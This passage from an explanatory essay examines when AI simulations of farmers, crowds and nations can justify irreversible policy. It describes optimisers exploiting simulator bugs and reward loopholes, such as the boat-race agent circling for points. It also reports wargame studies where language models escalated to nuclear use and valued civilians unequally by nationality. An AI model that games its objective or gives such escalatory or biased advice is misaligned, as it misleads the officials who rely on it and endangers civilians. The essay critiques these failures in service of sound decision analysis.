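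Interaction rules determine who hears from whom, in what order the agents act, and what they lose by taking each action. Finally, the program combines the results, for example by counting how many of the 10,000 agents joined.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the interaction rules can dominate the outcome. For example, if every agent hears about the neighbours' fences before deciding, more may join than if the letter arrives first. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation separate, so that researchers can change one at a time and see which is responsible for a result.

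Checking a simulation by running it many times can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two assumptions, with ten runs of every combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost about $5,000 with the cheaper model or $100,000 with the more capable one.

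### Three claims that need separate evidence

The ministry might assume that each agent answers as a particular farmer would, that the agents' answers match those of the farmers as a whole, or that agents who influence each other would produce the same collective outcome as the farmers under a new policy. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not enough to establish the others.

Suppose half the farmers would join, and the agents correctly predict the decisions of 85% of individual farmers. If every error is a reluctant farmer simulated as willing, the simulation will show 65% joining. Another simulation might get the total right but be wrong about which farmers join, which matters if the refusers own the most important banks.

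Collective outcomes can depend on even smaller differences. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with the example of a riot, and the same reasoning applies to farmers. Suppose one of 100 farmers will join whatever happens, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up joining. But if the farmer who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first farmer joins, even though the two groups would look almost identical in a survey.

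### Matching individuals and populations

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported one of the best results for simulating individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated about 81% of their own answers, so the researchers described the model as 85% as accurate as the participants.

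*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", agents built from people's earlier survey answers. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between people and their twins was only about 0.20. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 80% of farmers answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes is right 80% of the time but doesn't show which farmers would say no.

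The most worrying result for populations comes from *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. To see how this can happen, suppose 45% of small farmers and 55% of large ones support fencing. Giving both groups the average of 50% is wrong by 5 points for each. A model that answers 30% and 70% correctly identifies which group is more supportive, but is wrong by 15 points for each.

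Ratto found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and that they were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job. The ministry therefore cannot fix these errors with one standard correction.

Pew Research Center, which surveys the American public, also found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This lack of variety could badly mislead the ministry, because a few determined opponents could block a scheme that most farmers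 accept.

Simulated samples do better on familiar questions. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The pattern is still plausible, because the models' training data includes a great deal about Trump's approval ratings and nothing about the ministry's new scheme.

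Small changes in the set-up matter too. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that a newer model and extra information about respondents did not reliably improve accuracy, and one version was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration. A simulation can also give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared it with 21 simulated datasets. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

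### Predicting what an intervention changes

Language models have done better at predicting treatment effects, meaning how much an intervention changes an outcome. A model can give the wrong number of farmers who support fencing and still correctly predict that a higher payment would increase that number.

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to a summary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments by their effects, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

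*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the study found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have read. It was low for field experiments, which test what people do in ordinary life, and for differences in effect between groups. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If three letters would raise the number of farmers joining by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 would correlate perfectly with the truth, but a ministry that needs an extra 4 points would choose the third letter, expecting 6, and get only 3.

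*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported better results for field experiments. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, though it struggled with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments were already published, so the system may have done better because its language model had seen the results. Training models on human data can also improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for entirely new studies became 36% more aligned with people's answers.

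The best test so far is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The studies' results first became public after the models' training had ended. The main sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

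GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, forecast 862 effects from 21 of the papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from each other. For the height of adult men, that would be about 4 millimetres. Most of the real effects were also small, so it is fairer to compare this error with that of a simple rule that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. The rule's median error was 0.082. The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time.

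This impressive result makes it hard to argue that language models only repeat what they have read. But Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly from the study's plan, without simulating any of the participants. The result therefore supports asking a good model for a forecast, but gives no reason to believe a simulated society. Much of the total error also came from very large forecasting errors on a few papers, and large errors are the most important ones to avoid before an irreversible action.

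### How researchers validate simulated societies

There is much less evidence that interacting agents produce the right collective outcome. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which researchers tried to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. They judged the papers by whether the tests matched the simulation's purpose, used evidence from real people, and covered several runs.

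In 15 of the 35 papers, the only validation was subjective, usually somebody's judgement of whether the behaviour looked believable. Subjective judgement was the main method in 22. Some researchers had one language model rate another's output. Most papers relied on a single run, although the agents' behaviour is partly random. One person classified all the papers, so another reader might count a few differently.

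About half the papers did compare their results with something more objective, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older simulations. But these tests often didn't measure what the simulation was meant to explain. Realistic prose, for example, is weak evidence that a simulation correctly shows how a social media algorithm spreads rumours. A better test would compare how often agents and real users share a post after seeing it.

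Some collective results resemble human behaviour. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (Rathje, 2024) reports on chatbots that, like people, tend to connect with others similar to themselves. But Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. If the simulated farmers copy each other too readily, the simulation could show the whole basin joining when only a few farms would join in reality.

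Small changes in design can reverse a collective result, according to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). It proposes that researchers do more testing for stronger claims, with the least for exploring an idea and the most for advising on policy. The ministry could test its simulation by rewording the personas, changing the order in which agents act and switching language models. If the share of farmers who join moves from 62% to 35%, the simulation has not produced a usable estimate.

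### Whether accurate predictions show the right causes

A 2026 position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, argues that even if the simulation passes these checks and a pilot confirms its prediction that 60% of farmers will join, the match would not show why the simulated farmers joined. Three processes could produce the same figure. The model's training data may have included a similar scheme in which 60% joined. The prompt may have described the farmers as responsible people, and the model may have generated decisions to fit that description. Or the simulated farmers may really have persuaded each other.

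These explanations lead to different advice. If neighbours persuade each other, the ministry should recruit well-connected farmers first. If the model is repeating the result of an old scheme, its figure may stay close to 60% even when the ministry halves the payment, whereas real farmers would drop out.

Economists use the word "identification" for a study design that can separate one causal explanation from its rivals. Researchers could stop the simulated farmers from exchanging messages. If 60% still join the scheme, persuasion is not the reason. Researchers could also disguise the scheme so that the model does not recognise it, or remove flattering words from the personas. According to the position paper, a simulation can generate hypotheses and forecasts without such tests, but it cannot replace evidence from people.

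Defenders can reply that an accurate forecast is useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Vivalt notes that decision-makers often have no trial to rely on, in which case AI forecasts only have to be better than human ones. Officials rarely have an identification strategy for their own guesses either. Vivalt's results also answer part of the objection. Randomised trials measure causal effects, so a model that predicts many of them well has a record on counterfactual claims, unlike a model that only extends last year's weed map.

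The reply is convincing for choices that the ministry must make anyway and can correct later. For an irreversible action, a forecast has to be more than better than a guess. The threshold for releasing the insect without a trial stays at 0.80, however poor the alternative forecasts are. The position paper's objection also becomes more serious the less a policy resembles those in past trials.

### When the policy changes the behaviour

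In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. The models' equations summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the equations describe. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a model may fail when a government uses it to predict the effects of a new policy.

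The standard example is inflation. Records from the 1950s and 1960s suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. When workers and firms came to expect it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

The same thing could happen in the river basin. Suppose the weed would grow by 60% a year if nobody controlled it, and farmers kill 30% of it each year by spraying. The weed then grows by 12% a year, because 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The insect would eat 40% of what the spraying leaves. A model that treats spraying as constant multiplies 1.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 and gets about 0.67, so it predicts that the weed will shrink by a third each year and that only 2% will remain after ten years.

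Farmers who hear that the ministry has released an insect may stop paying for spray. If they do, the amount of weed is multiplied by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 each year, and about 66% remains after ten years. Twenty years of records cannot reveal this problem if farmers sprayed at the same rate throughout.

Lucas's remedy was to model the goals and constraints behind people's decisions, because those are more likely than the decisions themselves to stay the same when policy changes. A farmer's decision to spray, for example, depends partly on the price of spray and the damage the weed does. Language-model agents may seem to offer an easy way to do this. The ministry can tell them about the insect, and some may reply that they will stop spraying. That would be a valuable warning that a model with a fixed rate of spraying could not produce.

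The number of agents that stop may still be wrong. The agents learned from text that people wrote under earlier policies, and Li and Tao warn that agents trained to imitate people may do poorly in the unfamiliar conditions that counterfactual simulations explore. They also point out that many policies work by changing incentives, information or enforcement. A simulation that consists only of conversations can represent such a policy only as a sentence in a prompt. For example, it can tell an agent that inspections have doubled, but it can't give the agent's farm a 20% chance of a fine each year and make it pay.

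The trials in Vivalt's sample partly address the Lucas critique, since they introduced interventions that participants had not faced before. But in many trials only some people receive the intervention, while prices and other people's expectations stay much the same. A scheme for the whole basin could raise the price of fencing or lead farmers to hold out for a better offer.

### Simulated evacuations at a university

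*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a case in which officials used a generative agent simulation. The researchers worked with a university's emergency preparedness team for 16 months starting in May 2024, mainly with five of its members.

In the project's first version, 100 agents received a lockdown announcement and passed on news and misinformation. The officials cared about this problem but had no way to check the results, partly because real students talk in private online channels. The researchers and officials then switched to simulating the evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which anyone could watch.

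When the officials saw a version with 500 agents, they noticed what was missing, including aisles, disabled people and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The researchers added these, increased the number of agents to 3,000, and then watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were family and friends, and the worst congestion arose where students went to meet them. The simulation had included only students acting on their own.

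The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 produced their decisions and messages, while ordinary rules controlled their movement. One official said the simulation reproduced the 20 minutes people normally took to leave, which gave the team "some baseline trust". The officials then used it to explore a storm and a bomb threat. In the storm, opening an unused exit meant that 80% of the crowd could leave in 23% less time. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference. The team changed its volunteer training and its procedures for different emergencies, and began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible.

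This is good evidence that officials can learn from such a simulation, but not that it can predict an emergency. The researchers redesigned the simulation after watching the ceremony and then compared it with the same ceremony, which is closer to calibration than to validation. Forecasting the next year's ceremony would have been a better test, but only of how people leave a celebration, and frightened people may behave differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency or tested whether the new procedures made anyone safer.

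They suggest that simulations like theirs are most likely to be worthwhile when officials can observe a routine version of the event, change something themselves, and discuss the results in practical terms. Hospital staffing might qualify, but long-term climate adaptation and national security often don't, and irreversible decisions are common in those two fields. The university's new training, by contrast, is easy to change if it turns out to be wrong.

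### What the ministry can use simulated farmers for

The ministry could copy the most successful part of that project by showing an early version of the simulation to farmers and field officers, who may notice what the modellers left out. The simulation might also suggest possibilities nobody had considered, such as farmers giving up spraying. Neither use requires the agents to be accurate, because people check each idea before acting on it.

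The ministry could also have a language model rank ten versions of its letter, then test the best two on real farmers. The evidence from survey experiments supports this, although it comes mainly from the United States. The ministry should not rely on the predicted size of the effect, or assume that the same letter works best for every group.

The ministry needs data from real farmers to estimate how many would join, but simulated answers can make a small survey more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. In a simple version, the simulation predicts that 62% of all 10,000 farmers will join. The ministry then asks 300 of them, chosen at random, and 43% say yes. The simulation had predicted 61% for those 300, which is 18 points too high, so the ministry lowers its estimate for the basin from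 62% to 44%. This corrects errors in the simulated answers, but farmers who say yes in a survey may still never build a fence.

The evidence does not support using the simulated share as the main reason for releasing the insect. None of the studies above showed that interacting agents had correctly predicted the collective result of an untried policy. Suppose the release succeeds only if the insect spares the native plants, which has a 0.95 chance, and enough farmers fence their banks. If the two risks are independent, the chance that enough farmers fence must be at least about 0.84 for the release to reach the 0.80 threshold. The ministry can learn much more about that chance by offering the payments in one valley and counting the fences before it releases any insects.

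## Checking how the recommended policy was selected

So far, the ministry has examined the insect release as if it were the only policy the AI system had considered. But the system might have scored 1,000 policies, differing in which insect to use, where to release it and how much to pay farmers, and recommended the one that scored best. Choosing a policy this way makes its score misleading, even if the simulation is right on average.

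### Why the winner is probably worse than it looks

Each score combines a policy's true value with some error. Even if the errors average out to zero across all 1,000 policies, the winner's score tends to be too high, because a policy is more likely to come first if its error is in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

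Real policies differ in value, so searching does some good. Suppose the ministry's 1,000 policies are worth 0 on average, their true values have a standard deviation of 20, and the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 50. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the standard deviation of the scores is

√(20² + 50²) ≈ 53.9

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to be worth about 3.24 × 53.9, or 175.

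Its true value is much lower. The variance of the scores is 2,900, of which real differences between policies contribute only 400, or about 14%. On average, the same share of the winner's score is real:

expected true value = 175 × 400 / 2,900 ≈ 24

The other 150 points or so are error. The winner has a 10% chance of being worse than the average candidate. The best of the 1,000 policies would be worth about 65 points, but the search probably won't select it.

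| Policies searched | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 11 |
| 100 | 135 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 262 | 36 |

Searching a million policies instead of a thousand adds 87 points to the winning policy's score but only 12 to its true value. An AI system that can search more policies may therefore give slightly better advice while overstating the benefits more. Likewise, if the system picks the plan with the highest simulated chance of success, that estimate is probably too high, so the ministry should not compare it directly with the 0.80 threshold.

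Technology companies have the same problem with real experiments. When a company launches the changes that did best in its tests, the measured effects of those changes are often larger than the true effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta.

### Correcting the winning score

The calculation above is an example of shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average. The general formula is

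corrected value = m + k(S − m), where k = v / (v + e)

S is the policy's score, m is the average true value of the candidates, v is the variance of their true values and e is the variance of the errors.

If every policy has the same e, shrinkage lowers the winner's score but does not change which policy wins. The order can change when the simulation is more accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose spraying the weed more often scores only 60, but its error has a standard deviation of just 15 because the ministry has sprayed for decades. Its k is then 0.64, so its corrected value is about 38, higher than the apparent winner's 24.

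Estimating e is hard because modellers can see how widely the scores vary, but not how much of the variation is error. If they assumed that the errors had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 50, they would conclude that nearly all the variation was real, and would correct the winner's score only from 175 to 169. In an earlier paper on the Meta method, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that such corrections are sensitive to what analysts assume about the true values, perhaps especially after selection. The ministry needs an estimate of e from policies that have been carried out, where it can compare the simulated results with the real ones.

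Another option is to score the winner again in a second simulator. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the new score will average 24 and expose the problem, although a single new score could easily be off by 50. If the simulators share 80% of their error variance, perhaps because the same AI system wrote both, the second will repeat about 120 points of the winner's average error of about 150 in the first. The winner will then score about 144 in the second simulator, which the ministry would probably take as confirmation.

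### When a search exploits mistakes in the simulator

These calculations treat errors as random noise. But some errors are flaws in the code or equations that inflate the scores of one kind of policy, and a search can make their effects much worse. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 500, whatever its true value. A search of 100 policies has a 99% chance of avoiding the bug. A search of a million will almost certainly trigger it, and the winner's expected true value will then be 0 instead of 36. In this case, searching more leads to a worse policy as well as a less accurate score.

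Engineers have seen this happen. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search, similar to the genetic algorithm that Barnett and colleagues used for media policy, to design a system for stopping aircraft as they land. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues, reports that some designs scored almost perfectly even though they braked with enough force to kill a real pilot. The force was too large a number for the program to store, so the program recorded it as zero.

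David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) provides a clear example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the player found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the imitation, the monsters hardly fired at all. A player trained in that version survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random.

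Equally clear cases are harder to find in economics and epidemiology, probably because governments seldom carry out the winning policy exactly as simulated, but there are related warnings. In 2020, researchers at Salesforce used reinforcement learning to design taxes for a small simulated economy, and the simulated workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2021), Dylan Morris and colleagues worked out the best time-limited social distancing policy in a standard epidemic model and found that small mistakes in its timing led to a much higher peak of infections.

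The epidemic result suggests a quick test. The ministry can move the simulated release by two weeks, change the number of insects by 10% and score the policy again. If the score drops sharply, the policy depends on conditions that no field team could reproduce. The ministry should also find out which part of the simulation makes the recommended policy score higher than the alternatives, and have an ecologist check that part.

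### Keeping the search close to the evidence

Researchers have tried to stop programs from exploiting a simulator by penalising policies that it knows little about. A simple version is

penalised score = S − λu

where u measures how uncertain the simulation is about the policy and λ sets the size of the penalty. Modellers often estimate u by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

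Suppose the release scores 175 with u at 60, and extra spraying scores 60 with u at 15. If λ is 2, subtracting λu from each score puts the release ahead, 55 to 30. If λ is 3, spraying is ahead, 15 to −5. The data cannot determine how cautious to be, so somebody should choose λ before seeing which policy it favours.

This method can also miss serious errors that all the models share. If they all leave out the native plants, u will still be small. And a penalty for unfamiliar policies favours whatever governments have already tried, even if those policies are failing.

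Ha and Schmidhuber instead made their imitation of the game more random, so that the player could not rely on its quirks. In one of the more random versions, the player survived for 918 steps, compared with 1,092 in the real game. The ministry could similarly vary the weather, the insect's diet and farmers' behaviour during the search, and prefer a policy that does reasonably well under all these conditions. This would protect only against the kinds of variation the ministry thought to include.

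### What the objective counts

A search can also find a policy that scores well but doesn't do what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It scored on average about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. The simulator worked correctly, but the points were a poor measure of racing.

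The period that the objective covers can determine which policy is selected. Suppose the release brings a benefit of 10 a year for 30 years, and the loss of native plants then causes harm of 15 a year forever. A simulation that stops after 30 years would count only the benefits.

If the simulation continues, the answer depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of an effect for each year of delay. An effect worth x after t years counts today as

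x / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the discount rate. At 5%, the release has a total value of about +84. At 2%, the total is about −190. The advice reverses at roughly 3.1%, although nothing about the insect has changed. Discounting has had a similar influence on climate policy. In 2007, the economist William Nordhaus put the discounting assumptions of the Stern Review, a report for the British government, into his own climate model. The carbon tax it recommended became about ten times higher.

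The weights given to different people matter just as much. Suppose the release would give farmers 80 points and take 50 from fishing villages downstream, while clearing the weed by hand would give farmers 20 and the villages 5. If the objective adds these up, the release scores 30 and clearing by hand scores 25. If each point for the villages counts for 20% more because the villages are poorer, clearing by hand scores 26 and the release scores 20.

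The objective may also ignore irreversibility. Suppose two policies each have an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 150. If the simulation runs both to the end, each scores 50. But if the ministry could stop one early and limit the loss to 30, that policy would score 74. To capture the difference, modellers can simulate plans that include later decisions, such as stopping if native plants decline by 5%. Subtracting a separate penalty for the lost chance to stop would then count the same loss twice.

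The ministry should ask for the ranking under several reasonable periods, discount rates and weights. If the release ranks first under all of them, the choice of objective matters little. If it ranks first under only some, ministers should make that choice.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with simulated wars show how much the objective and the wording can affect AI advice about the most irreversible decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models played the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

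Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%, and telling it to think about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, and such a large change in the advice from a short instruction is not entirely reassuring.

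The most widely discussed study is Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games, choosing each turn from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, for example on major cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them the program had randomly escalated a less extreme choice to represent an accident.

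Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

The rules of the game also rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated was often acting in line with its objective. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The rules for winning did not count deaths. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

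League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. Their AI players avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, so this is still a hypothesis worth testing.

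Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. When the nuclear power was already winning easily, the launch rate in English ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the same English text, an instruction to reason in English raised its rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

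*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy involving real countries. On questions about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but recommended using them in under 2%. The share recommending a threat or use averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

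| Study | What the models had to do | How often they chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a contest in which escalation gained territory | At least once in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Advise a side that could win at once by launching | 0% to 100% of answers, depending on the model, situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

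The gap between 95% and 2% arises partly because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of choices. In Payne's games, the two players together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. Differences in the models, rules and situations probably explain the rest.

None of these rates estimates how likely a real leader is to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about the models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgement. They suggest that models might escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than compromise, and because governments exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Jensen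 and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier study in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

The experiments are more informative about AI advice itself, which can change with the language, the deadline, the definition of winning or simply another run. Some differences in advice between countries may be justified by their different nuclear policies, but others are hard to defend. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test that asked a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether to save 1,000 civilians by a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The model chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The related Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

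Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can check. That seems a reasonable standard for irreversible military action. At a minimum, advisers should repeat the simulation many times, swap the countries' names, remove the deadline and change what counts as winning. If the recommendation to strike disappears under changes that should not matter, it is not a sound basis for acting. Consistency alone is not enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on the escalation questions, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

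## Looking for a smaller, staged or reversible action

After all these checks, the ministry may still have three credible models of the river basin. In models A and B, the insect controls the weed and harms nothing else. In model C, it starts eating native plants when the weed becomes scarce. The ministry may do better to look for an action that has tolerable results in all three models than to keep arguing about which model is best.

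### How robust decision making works

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for finding such actions called robust decision making. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve people's interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out the method as a cycle of four steps, which the ministry could follow.

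The ministry starts by writing down a proposed action, a definition of success and a list of what it doesn't know. It might propose the basin-wide release and define success as halving the weed within ten years while losing no more than 5% of the native plants. The unknowns would include which model is right, how many insects survive the winter and whether farmers stop spraying.

Analysts then simulate the release under many combinations of the unknowns, each of which they call a future. Three models and 400 combinations of weather and behaviour would give 1,200 futures. The analysts don't have to estimate how probable each future is.

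In the third step, a computer searches the results for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. It might find that the release nearly always fails when model C is right and the weed shrinks to less than a tenth of the native plants. Such a condition is more useful than an overall failure rate of 28%, because that rate depends on how many futures of each kind the analysts included.

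People then use the failure conditions to revise the action, for example by adding an island trial. The analysts run the new version through the same futures and search again for failure conditions, since the revision may have new weaknesses. The cycle ends when the ministry can accept the remaining failures.

AI systems are well suited to this work because a system that can score a million policies can use the same capacity to search for ways one policy might fail. That is probably a better use of the system before an irreversible action. But it can find only failures that at least one of the models can represent. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The warning is fair about relying on a single forecast, but each of the 1,200 runs is still a prediction of what would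 happen if its assumptions were true.

### The regret table

The ministry can again use the minimax regret rule to compare the options under the three models. The rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available score. As before, the island trial is perfect and costs 10.

| Option | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
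| Full release | 100 | 100 | −400 | 400 |
| Island trial, then release only if safe | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The trial is never the best choice under any model, but it is never more than 10 points behind, so the rule favours it.

Choosing by the worst case would still mean no release. If each model has a probability of one third, the trial has the highest expected value, so that rule and the regret rule both favor it. The trial scores 57, no release 0 and full release −67.

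The regret rule does not use probabilities, which matters when the evidence strongly favours one side. If A and B had a combined probability of 0.99, full release would have an expected score of 95 and the trial 89. Caution would lose only 6 points here, but the loss grows if the trial itself takes more off the score. If the trial took off 60 points and the combined probability were 0.95, full release would have an expected score of 75 and the trial only 35, but the regret rule would still lead to the trial.

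Ignoring probabilities also helps when an AI system writes the models, because many of them may be near copies. If the system added 17 copies of model A and the ministry weighted all 20 models equally, the expected score of full release would rise from −67 to 75 without any new evidence, but the regrets would stay the same.

However, one far-fetched model can decide the result. If somebody added a model in which the trial caused a loss of 500, the regret rule would select the no-release option, however improbable that model was. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the ranking. An option that scored −500 under A and B but 200 under C would raise the largest regret to 210 for the trial and 200 for no release, which would put no release above the trial.

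The regret table is therefore a good way to find a compromise and to see which models make compromise difficult. Before acting on a compromise, the ministry should check that it also has a good expected score across the range of probabilities its advisers can defend.

### Planning for drought on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. From 2010 to 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, used robust decision making in a joint study with seven states. The agency's planning model simulated the river month by month until 2060, in 23,508 futures with different flows, demands and operating rules. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

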